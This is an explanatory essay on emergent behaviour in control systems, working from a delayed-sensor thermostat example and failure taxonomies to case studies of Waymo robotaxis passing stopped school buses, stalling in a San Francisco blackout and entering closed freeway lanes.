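# Emergent behaviour in deployed control systems: how targeted improvements cause unintended failures as control widens

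## Controllers, feedback and emergent behaviour

A controller is a device or program that measures something and acts to keep it near a target or to achieve a goal. Thermostats, autopilots, cruise control and the software that drives a robotaxi are controllers. The part of the world that a controller acts on, such as a room, a road, an aircraft or a power grid, is the controlled process. Engineers often revise controllers, usually to improve one aspect of their behaviour without changing the rest. Such a targeted change sometimes has an unintended effect. In 2025, a software release led some of Waymo's driverless taxis to drive past stopped school buses, and the company had to recall the software.

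Often the failure lies in an interaction rather than in any single part. The change alters how the controller's rules interact with each other, or how the controller interacts with copies of itself, other controllers or people. Engineers and computer scientists use the term "emergent behaviour" for behaviour of a whole system that nobody specified and that inspecting the parts separately does not reveal.

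### A thermostat with a late sensor

A thermostat reads the temperature of a room, compares it with a target and turns the heating up or down. The heating changes the temperature and therefore the next reading. This cycle, in which a controller's actions change what it measures next, is a feedback loop. A boiler on a timer has no such loop. A control textbook from Pearson calls the boiler's arrangement open-loop and the thermostat's closed-loop. A closed-loop controller doesn't have to track most of the conditions that affect what it measures. The complexity institute NECSI points out that a heating system that did not measure the room's temperature would have to keep track of the furnace flame, the open windows, the wind and the sunlight.

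A specification is the written or programmed statement of what the controller should do. "Keep the room at 20 °C" is a specification, but it leaves out much of what the occupant cares about, such as a steady temperature, a boiler that does not switch on and off every minute, and a reasonable bill.

Every physical feedback path has some delay, as lecture notes from Brown University observe, and the delay can destabilise the loop. Suppose that a heating and cooling system works in ten-minute intervals in a well-insulated room. In each interval it changes the temperature by a share *k* of the gap between the target and the sensor's reading. The sensor has a thick casing, so its reading is ten minutes old:

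next temperature = current temperature + *k* × (20 − temperature ten minutes ago)

The room has been at 16 °C for some time. The installer cautiously sets *k* to 0.25. When the occupant complains that the room takes about an hour to warm up, the installer raises *k* to 1 so that the system closes the whole measured gap in one interval.

| Minutes | *k* = 0.25, late sensor | *k* = 1, prompt sensor | *k* = 1, late sensor |
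|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 18.0 | 20 | 24 |
| 30 | 18.8 | 20 | 24 |
| 40 | 19.3 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 19.6 | 20 | 16 |
| 60 | 19.8 | 20 | 16 |
| 70 | 19.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 80 | 19.9 | 20 | 24 |

With a prompt sensor, the new setting brings the room to 20 °C in ten minutes and keeps it there. With the late sensor, the room also reaches 20 °C in ten minutes, but the thermostat is still using the old reading of 16 °C and heats the room by another four degrees. When the reading finally shows the overheating, the system cools the room, and the same delay makes it cool too far. The swing between 16 and 24 °C repeats every hour and never shrinks.

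The room's behaviour depends on *k*. Up to 0.25, the temperature settles without overshooting. Between 0.25 and 1 it overshoots, but the swings shrink. At 1 the swings persist, and above 1 they grow. *Feedback loop*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, explains that delays shift the correction relative to the disturbance, and that the loop is unstable if the shift reaches 180 degrees (half a cycle) while the loop still amplifies the signal. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the temperature further in the direction it is already moving. The companion page, *Feedback control*, adds that a system with perfect error correction in theory may still oscillate or diverge in practice if its designers have characterised the loop poorly, which is roughly what happened to the installer.

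The sensor was just as slow before the change, but at *k* = 0.25 its delay did no visible harm. A latent interaction is a conflict like this between two parts that has no effect until some change or condition activates it.

### What counts as emergent

Much of the vocabulary for these failures comes from the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul's *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), which observes that complex systems often behave in ways that are hard to predict from the behaviour of their components. *Emergent (Mis)behavior* (2010), a programmer's blog post, gives a stricter definition from the same paper, that emergent behaviour cannot be predicted by analysis at any level simpler than the system as a whole. The programmer's bond-allocation program kept hanging under load because all its threads would suddenly queue for the same resource, for no reason visible in the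 code, much as cars on a motorway bunch into a jam with no accident ahead.

Mogul also sorted emergent misbehaviour into types. *Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems* (Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg, 2020), a study for the UK's National Infrastructure Commission, lists five of them. In thrashing, parts compete for a scarce resource and access to it keeps switching between them, as when a computer is so short of memory that it spends its time moving data to and from the disk. In unwanted synchronisation, parts that normally act independently fall into step. This happened to pedestrians on London's Millennium Bridge shortly after it opened. The deck moved, people adjusted their gait to keep their balance, and they began to walk in step, which moved the deck more. According to *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), Floyd and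 Jacobson had modelled how the messages that network routers exchange can synchronise the routers and overload the network.

The unwanted oscillation seen in thermostats can also occur in other systems. *Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) studies it in networks of programs that share resources without central control. If every program receives an out-of-date report that one server is idle, they all send their work there. The server is soon overloaded, and once the report catches up, they all leave together. Each decision was reasonable given the information available. Klein and colleagues describe the selective use of misinformation as one remedy.

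Deadlock is a permanent halt caused by circular waiting. Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues explain it in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)* with a seat-reservation system that runs two kinds of process. The first kind locks the payment record and then the seat record, and the second locks them in the opposite order. Any number of processes can run together indefinitely without deadlock if they are all of the same kind. When both kinds run together, one process will eventually hold the payment record while it waits for the seat record, and another will hold the seat record while it waits for the payment record, so neither can ever continue.

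In a livelock, the parts keep reacting to one another but make no progress, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Repairs can produce a similar result. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes robots that escape a deadlock by changing which of them waits for which, but then cause another deadlock that leads back to the first.

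In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI International, John Rushby asks of these failures, "Emergent or just unexpected?" He answers that they are probably just unexpected, although in complicated enough settings it may be useful to treat them as different in kind from the usual ones. He gives the example of traffic jams, which look emergent until someone adds a rule to the model of the individual driver that a faster car in heavy traffic cannot overtake a slower one, so it has to brake. Better models predict even the phantom jams. The jam is then what Rushby calls resultant, a straightforward consequence of how the parts behave. On this view, behaviour seems emergent where current theory is weak, so what counts as emergent changes as theory improves.

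Gomez (2009) went further in *11/3 Reviews*, a thread of graduate students' comments on Mogul's paper. He argued that ants and drivers act without any view of the whole, but a programmer generally has one, so a programmer who fails to foresee what a program will do has simply written a buggy program. In the same thread, James Tavares reacted similarly to Mogul's examples: "that's a bad design; someone should fix that bug".

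Kopetz and colleagues respond by removing the observer from the definition. They call a phenomenon emergent if it is of a new kind compared with anything the parts do in isolation, whether or not it surprises anyone. Deadlock baffled people at first, and although it was fully explained by about 1970, it is still emergent in their sense because a process running alone never halts permanently. A drawback of this definition is that it also covers intended successes. Their other examples include a group of clocks that together keep good time even when one fails, as their designers intended.

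Gomez's objection is strong where one architect sees the whole system, but much weaker where nobody does, as on a public road or a national grid. In either setting, the choice of word makes little difference to the people who have to find the fault. The reservation deadlock may be a plain bug, but testing the two kinds of process separately will still not uncover it. The definition at the start of this section is based on that practical difficulty, so a fault can meet it and still be fully explained afterwards.

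### When every part meets its specification

A heating system can fail because a component breaks, as when the heating element burns out. It can fail because a component violates its specification, as when a programming error makes the thermostat hold 22 °C instead of the specified 20 °C. It can also fail when every component works as specified. In the table above, the sensor's readings are ten minutes late, as its data sheet allows, the thermostat corrects exactly the gap it reads, and the heater delivers the heat the thermostat calls for, yet the room is unbearable. An engineer can find the burnt-out element by inspection and the programming error by comparing the thermostat with its specification, but neither method will find a fault in the third system.

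Rushby describes two ways a system can fail even though engineers have verified both its components and its design. In the first, nobody anticipated a requirement. The engineers prove that the system has properties P, Q and R, but it fails because it lacks a property S that they never specified. Sometimes they could hardly have specified S for individual components. "The temperature should not swing", for example, describes a room and would not appear on a sensor's data sheet. In the second, nobody anticipated an interaction. The engineers verify that components A and B together deliver P, and that A and C together deliver Q. But some behaviour of C, perhaps the way it fails, disrupts the interaction between A and B, so P no longer holds when all three run together. Rushby gives this as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines. He traces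 both failures to ignorance of the requirements, of everything each component can do, or of how components affect one another.

The railway disruption at London's Victoria and London Bridge stations in December 2019 comes close to a pure case of emergent behaviour. According to Carhart and colleagues, the supply voltage fluctuated, and protection equipment disconnected the signals to prevent damage. The backup supplies stayed off because they were designed to start only when power was lost. Each component followed its own rules. Had the supply failed outright, the backups would presumably have started. Carhart and colleagues acknowledge that when they wrote, nobody had settled whether the voltage had gone outside its agreed limits. If it had, the supply itself was in breach.

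LibreTexts' *War Stories*, a textbook chapter on surprises in protocol design, describes a file server that kept no record of the requests it had already handled. A client that got no answer in time sent its request again, which is sensible when a network sometimes loses messages. The server could not recognise the duplicate, so it did the work twice, which is harmless when it has spare capacity. Near full capacity, however, the duplicate work lengthened the queue, which made more clients time out and send more duplicates. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* treats such failures as fundamentally different from crashes and faulty parts, because they are sustained by feedback loops between components that each work correctly.

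So improving a part does not necessarily improve the whole. Carhart and colleagues say it is conceivable that a component that looks better locally could create incompatibilities elsewhere and bring down the larger system, but they give no example. The installer's thermostat shows that even a small change can cause this kind of problem.

### How control widens

The scope of control is how much a controller governs, and it can widen in four ways.

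Raising *k* from 0.25 to 1 made the controller's actions strong enough that a previously harmless delay caused a permanent oscillation.

A controller can work in more conditions than those it was tuned in, but a setting that suits a well-insulated room with a fast sensor may not suit a draughty hall with a slow one. An installer who tuned the controller in the room has no evidence about how it will behave in the hall.

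Control can also widen when more copies of the same controller are in use. One thermostat that comes on at six in the morning makes no difference to the electricity supply, but a million with the same factory setting cause a sudden peak in demand. Engineers use the term common-mode failure when many units fail together because they share a design, a setting or a dependency. An owner who tests a single unit at home will not detect this risk.

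A controller can also have more links to other systems. A thermostat that takes instructions from an electricity company, a phone and a burglar alarm has three new links, each to a system with a specification written by someone else. Rushby's component C becomes relevant at these links.

Copies and links also make checking harder, because each added device multiplies the number of joint states. Ten devices that can each be on or off have 1,024 joint states, and twenty have more than a million. *The Singularity Theory of Concurrent Programs* (2025) states that the number of joint states of programs running at the same time grows exponentially with the number of processes, so checking them all is infeasible for anything but the most trivial system. In 2006, Mogul expected more unwanted emergent behaviour as software became more complex, more interconnected and more widely spread.

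We need actual cases to judge how far that expectation holds for controllers. We can compare them by asking what the engineers changed, what they meant to improve, what happened instead, how anyone noticed, and what fixed it. In the thermostat example, the installer raised *k* to warm the room faster, and the temperature began to swing between 16 and 24 °C. The occupant noticed within the hour, though few deployed systems have anyone so well placed to notice and report a problem. Either a lower *k* or a faster sensor would stop the swings.

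## Waymo's 2025 software release and the stopped school buses

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. An automated driving system, made up of sensors, computers and software, controls each car. In September 2025, the cars began passing stopped school buses more often.

When an American school bus lets children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers must stop and wait until the bus turns off the lights and folds the arm away, since a child may be crossing. Waymo traced some of its cars' violations of this rule to a single software release. It described the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety.

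### An old rule and a new prediction

Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and to move if they were blocking one. The rule is sensible because a taxi might otherwise sit in front of a bus that is trying to pull out. It was in the software well before the problems with stopped school buses began.

The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do, but left the priority rule as it was. The recall report does not state what Waymo hoped to gain from the new method. Any driving system needs such predictions because it has to choose a path before the vehicles around it move. The priority rule also used them, since whether a car is in a bus's way depends on where the bus is about to go. With the new method, the software sometimes classed a car that was yielding to a school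 bus as an obstruction to that bus or to another priority vehicle. The rule then applied, and the car drove past the bus's flashing lights.

Waymo has not published the software, so the table below reconstructs the logic from the company's description.

| Software | Does the software class the car as an obstruction? | School bus rule | Priority rule | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the August release | No | Wait | Not triggered | Waits |
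| August release, ordinary encounter | No | Wait | Not triggered | Waits |
| August release, faulty encounter | Yes | Wait | Move | Drives on |
| After the November fix | Yes or no | Wait | Ranks below the school bus rule | Waits |

The two rules conflict only in the third row, where the priority rule took precedence. If the August release did not change the rules, as Waymo's account implies, then their ranking had always been wrong but had done no harm, because the two had never required different actions at a stopped school bus. This is a latent interaction, like the one with the thermostat's slow sensor. It would have been hard to find by reviewing the change, because engineers would have found the priority rule unaltered, and the new predictions may well have matched what road users went on to do more closely, on average, than the old ones.

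Waymo's fix changed the ranking so that moving out of another vehicle's way no longer takes precedence over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo could presumably have gone back to the old prediction method instead, but the conflict would have remained, and a later release could have exposed it. The same update included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo does not describe, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of any later improvement came from the new ranking.

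Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, points out in his early 2026 post *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a loading bus won't move until it has closed its door and turned off its signals, so a car waiting for it has no reason to make room. On that view, the priority rule lacked an exception from the start, which is close to Rushby's case of a requirement that nobody wrote down.

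### From the first event to the recall

The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected the incident, which the company later recognised as the first known case of the fault. The first traffic citation that Waymo links to the fault dates from 25 September.

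In October, Waymo's engineers traced the rising rate of such events to its cause. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed the report on 10 December. Waymo owns all 3,067 affected vehicles and had already updated them, so none had to go to a garage. Waymo attributes 12 citations and no collisions to the fault. The last citation was on 14 November.

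NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless car that came out of a side street beside a stopped bus, halted, then steered around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing close to children who were getting off. This happened on 22 September, the same date as Waymo's first known case, but that was a separate incident in which the car slowed to 5 mph. TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports that Waymo gave a different explanation for Atlanta, that neither the lights nor the stop sign was visible from the car's position.

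FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, reviewed video from its own buses after learning of the Atlanta case. No bus driver had reported a problem, but the district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and they had repeatedly recorded Waymo's cars passing stopped buses. Waymo had this information too, because the district mails each ticket to the vehicle's owner. A district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the company had paid every ticket on time.

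Most known violations come from Austin, and The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) suggests that the cameras are part of the reason. Other cities may have had similar incidents that nobody filmed. In October, NHTSA knew of only one case, but Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought others had very likely occurred.

The recall came after prompting from NHTSA. On 24 November 2025, Tanya Topka, the agency's director of defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo had finished installing the fix a week before the email.

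### Violations after the fix

On 20 November, the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) told Waymo in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five of them came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. Austin ISD concluded that the updates were clearly not working as intended.

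The dates do not support that conclusion. The 19 videos run from 19 August to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo did not finish updating the fleet until 17 November. All five cars could still have been running the old software. The five violations do show that Waymo gave its assurance too early, on the day the rollout began.

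Later violations are harder to explain away. On 1 December a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district told Fox Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*). That month the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for a four-hour test. Two or three more violations followed, the district's transport director told Ekbatani (2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*), and the total was 24 by mid-January. The Texas Tribune reported 25 tickets by early March. Another violation on 25 March became part of a federal investigation, according to Talk1370 (*NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*).

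On these figures, Austin went from 1.5 violations a week to a total of about six in the sixteen weeks after the fix. The numbers are small and the second period includes the winter holidays, but the drop is consistent with the fix having removed one cause and left others.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) provides direct evidence of at least one other cause. It gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, on a violation of 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus, and it stayed put while other cars drove past. It then sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan,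 answered "No", and the car drove on with the stop arms still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers.

In the NTSB's account, the car stopped correctly, but its software then acted on a wrong answer from a remote agent. The priority rule played no part. Five weeks earlier, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked what criteria the software or a remote agent could use to decide that a car may pass a stopped school bus.

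Several other violations have no public explanation. Koopman objects that Waymo's account does not match many of the videos, in which the cars neither stop nor visibly slow down. The transport director in Austin similarly said that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, where a driver may halt briefly and go, and that some do not stop at all. The recall covers cars that were "stopped or stopping", so a car that never slowed falls outside it. Waymo tied 12 citations to the fault, which leaves at least seven of the 19 violations in Austin's videos unexplained.

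Koopman and Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, both suspect a deeper change in the architecture of Waymo's software. Cummings told The Verge that the incidents had the hallmarks of such a change. In older designs, separate modules detect objects, classify them and apply explicit driving rules. In end-to-end learning, a single model trained on large amounts of driving turns sensor data into driving decisions. Waymo says publicly that it combines the two approaches. The recall report mentions a new prediction method, but that is a much narrower change. The critics' explanation is still a guess, because neither offers evidence beyond the timing and pattern of the failures.

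In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether the recall fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has kept the totals confidential and that the query is not a finding that the fix failed.

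NHTSA's count, with most incidents after the fix, is puzzling because 19 of Austin's roughly 26 known violations came before it. Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to Claims Journal, too few to put most of the combined total after the fix even if all six happened then. NHTSA must have counted many incidents from other cities, or incidents that never led to a ticket. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if the rate had dropped a lot. But the fix did not end the problem if most incidents came after it. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. Citations are a weak measure of improvement because they depend heavily on which buses carry cameras.

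### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. In January, after further violations, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, was still confident that the cars were safer there than human drivers, Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reported.

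There is little public evidence for this. Peña cited 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, but a fleet could have an excellent crash record and still pass school buses illegally more often than human drivers do. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives no rates for human drivers or Waymo's vehicles.

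Koopman used the Austin figures to compare Waymo with other drivers. The district had issued more than 7,000 tickets, 24 of them to Waymo. With about 200 Waymo cars in the city, that is 12 tickets for every 100 cars, against roughly one per 100 for everyone else. But a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day, so the gap per mile is smaller. NHTSA's October 2025 figures, two million miles a week for an estimated 2,000 cars, work out at 1,000 miles a week per car, perhaps four times what a private car covers. Per mile, Waymo's cars would therefore be ticketed at about three times the rate of other cars. Waymo's claim also concerns the updated software, and 19 of the 24 violations predate the fix. The remaining five are too few, and the figures too rough, to show whether Waymo's cars or other drivers do better.

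A fair comparison would divide violations by encounters with stopped school buses. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo to report the number of encounters for every car in the fleet.

Human drivers seem to respond better to tickets. About 98% of the drivers the Austin district ticketed in the first half of the school year did not get a second ticket. "The Waymos were not learning," the police official told The Texas Tribune. A ticket normally corrects the one driver who receives it, but every Waymo car runs the same software, so in effect a single driver kept reoffending until the company changed the program. The shared software also let Waymo update the whole fleet in twelve days once it had a correction.

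Austin ISD had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law, a step that did not depend on finding the cause. Koopman similarly argued that Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from the conditions in which its driving system was meant to work until it had a proven fix, for instance by routing cars away from bus stops at the times that school districts publish. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and kept its cars running. The violation that the NTSB examined took place at about 7:55 a.m., within the hours covered by the district's request.

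## Robotaxis on freeways and in a city blackout

Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses after a software release. As Waymo put more cars on the road and sent them into more kinds of traffic, the same driving system also failed in ways that the company has not blamed on any release. The school-bus recall in December 2025 covered 3,067 cars. Two recalls in November 2026 each covered 4,488, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In the same eleven months, the service spread from five metropolitan areas to 15.

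### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*). Police directed traffic, and the city advised people to stay at home. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, brought them back to their depots in groups, and resumed service a day later.

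The cars already had a rule to treat junctions with dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers halt and take turns. They could also request confirmation of their plan from a remote worker before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to its 23 December post *Autonomously navigating the real world*. On the day of the blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests for confirmation came in a burst. The staff fell behind, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

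It was reasonable for a car that was unsure about a dark junction to ask a worker for help, and one question took little of the worker's time. On an ordinary day, cars ask for help at different times. In the blackout, many cars had the same problem at once, and they all depended on the same group of workers.

Waymo's post gives no figures for the requests or the staff, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each moving car in the blackout area needs a confirmation every 20 minutes on average, and the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If there are 200 cars, they send 10 requests a minute and the staff keep up. If there are 800, they send 40 a minute at first, twice what the staff can answer, and the queue grows by 20 cars a minute.

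The queue does not grow for ever, because a car that is waiting for an answer does not reach another dark signal. It levels off when the cars that are still moving send only 20 requests a minute between them. That takes 400 moving cars, so the other 400 are standing still. The general formula is:

cars waiting = cars in the area − (answers per minute × minutes between one car's requests)

| Cars in the blackout area | Requests per minute at first | Cars waiting once the queue levels off | Wait for an answer |
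|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | Hardly any | Seconds |
| 600 | 30 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 800 | 40 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 1,600 | 80 | 1,200 | 60 minutes |

The staff in this example can handle about 400 cars, or slightly fewer because requests arrive unevenly. Extra cars barely affect the wait until the fleet reaches that limit, after which each one adds another stationary car to the street. A company that had tested the procedure with 200 cars, or in an outage affecting only a few blocks, would have found that it worked and had no warning of the limit.

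Waymo responded with an update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the example, if each car requested a check every 80 minutes instead of every 20, the limit would rise from 400 cars to 1,600, which a larger fleet could still reach. A drawback is that the cars now rely less on human checks at junctions where Waymo once wanted them. How much that matters depends on how often the remote staff used to correct a bad plan, which Waymo has not said in its post. The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

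The real jam was probably worse than this arithmetic suggests, because a stationary car is also an obstacle. If the obstructions made moving cars ask for help every 10 minutes instead of every 20, then 600 of the 800 cars in the example would end up standing still. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, the remote staff may have to free particular cars before others. Smith thinks this may be difficult when the whole approach, including remote assistance, treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. For instance, staff who answer requests in the order they arrive may spend time on a car that cannot move until they have helped the one in front.

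Smith had seen poor methods for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and suspected that they could lengthen delays well beyond what a staff shortage would explain. He also speculated that the power cut might have brought down the wireless links to the cars, or that the cars might have rejected the staff's recommendations. In an account that Smith later added to his post, Waymo mentioned a backlog but neither of the other two possibilities.

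Smith also objects to what the cars did while they waited. Under SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving, a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over. A level 4 system has to manage without one, if necessary by bringing the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as parked at the roadside. Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what qualifies as such a condition. He thinks a system that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. A few dozen cars pausing in the same district can hold up an ambulance, even if one car pausing at a quiet junction does little harm.

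The details of the jam were more surprising than its general form. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that accounted for overwhelmed remote assistants and automated vehicles blocking the road. In late 2024, an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation had also recommended planning for emergencies. Gomez would probably call the jam an ordinary design error, though testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the error.

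### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A spokesperson told Paoletto that Waymo's cars had already been driving on California's highways for years (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

The events that led to the first freeway recall began five months later in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Nobody was hurt and no car crashed in any of the 13 events, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving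 Through Work Zones*.

Waymo decided on 8 June to issue a recall. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the failure to software that gave too high a priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or did both.

The first of these causes resembles the school-bus fault. For example, a car closing on a slow lorry beside a row of cones could brake or move through a gap in the cones into the closed lane. If the software ranks avoiding the lorry above staying out of the closed lane, it may choose the gap. This ranking does no harm as long as every way round a hazard leads into an open lane. This is another latent interaction, and here the car's location activated it. Waymo does not say in the filing which hazards its cars were avoiding, so the lorry is only a guess at the kind of situation involved.

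Twelve of the 13 entries took place on two days. It is unclear from the filing whether the cars on each day entered at the same spot, but that would be the natural explanation. Since the cars share their software, a layout of cones that misleads one will mislead any other that approaches in the same way. Smith's complaint about treating cars as independent applies here too, because the other cars could have been steered away if the fleet had shared what happened to the first. Waymo improved how its cars learned of closures after the Phoenix entries, but seven cars went through the cones a month later.

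Waymo began installing a fix on 16 June. The new software recognised work zones better, prioritised them more appropriately over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. It also improved how a car in a possible work zone responded to emergency vehicles. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in May a couple in San Francisco were in a Waymo that sped through a construction zone with police behind it. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff do more for a car that had entered one. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June, and all the driverless cars had the new software by 29 June.

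The entries continued, with eight listed in Waymo's next filing between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, so that they would come across fewer closed lanes. 凤凰网's *Waymo召回近4500辆Robotaxi自动驾驶车辆，高速运营遭官方叫停* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, describes this as an update to the approved scope of operation. Three days after the change, three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

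On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, added a condition to Waymo's permit that barred its driverless cars from freeways. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited two incidents. In one, three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Drivers should normally overtake slow vehicles on a freeway, but not when those vehicles are police cars deliberately slowing traffic, so a rule about overtaking has to include that exception.

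Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, but Waymo's filing lists three entries on 9 November. These could be two separate incidents or one with a mistaken date. If they are separate, the Burlingame entries happened before the narrowing of 6 November and can't show how well it worked, but the 9 November entries are still evidence against it.

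Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which lie outside the DMV's jurisdiction. It filed a new recall on 19 November. The June recall had covered only the fifth generation of the driving system, and this one covers the sixth as well. The fault, as quoted by Wilkins, was "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. That wording suggests that the June update did not fix the recognition problem, even if it improved how the system ranked hazards.

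A Waymo spokesperson called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", Potter reports. Eleven entries in 40 days are a lot for isolated incidents, though none caused a collision or an injury. A fair judgement would also need the number of closures that the cars passed correctly, which none of these accounts includes. Without it, nobody outside the company can work out whether the June remedy made entries rarer.

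As of 30 November 2026, Waymo was still working on a remedy, and its cars were using freeways only for tests with a trained specialist on board. Before its driverless cars can return to California's freeways, Waymo has to convince the DMV that they can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable.

### A changed program or a new setting

One way to tell whether a software change caused a failure or a new setting exposed it is to check whether the previous version would have prevented it. The previous version would have prevented at least some of the school-bus violations, because the August release activated the conflict. In the freeway filings, Waymo does not blame a release. The June recall covers systems produced from March 2022 to May 2026, which is consistent with a weakness that was present from the start. Keeping the cars off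 the freeway prevented further entries. In the blackout, cars running an older version would probably still have requested confirmation, but a smaller fleet would have produced a shorter queue.

When a software change causes a failure, an engineer may find it by comparing the two versions of the program, though the school-bus fault would have been hard to spot that way. When only the setting is new, there is no changed code to examine. The engineer has to list what is different about the new place, such as cones that close one lane while traffic continues in the next, and ask which old rules relied on those things being absent.

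In practice, the types can be hard to tell apart. Waymo updates its software often, so an update may have contributed to the freeway entries without appearing in the filings. Freeways were also not entirely new to the system, which had driven on them for years before the public service began. The public service probably added more trips, at more times and past more roadworks, and more trips alone will expose the system to rare situations.

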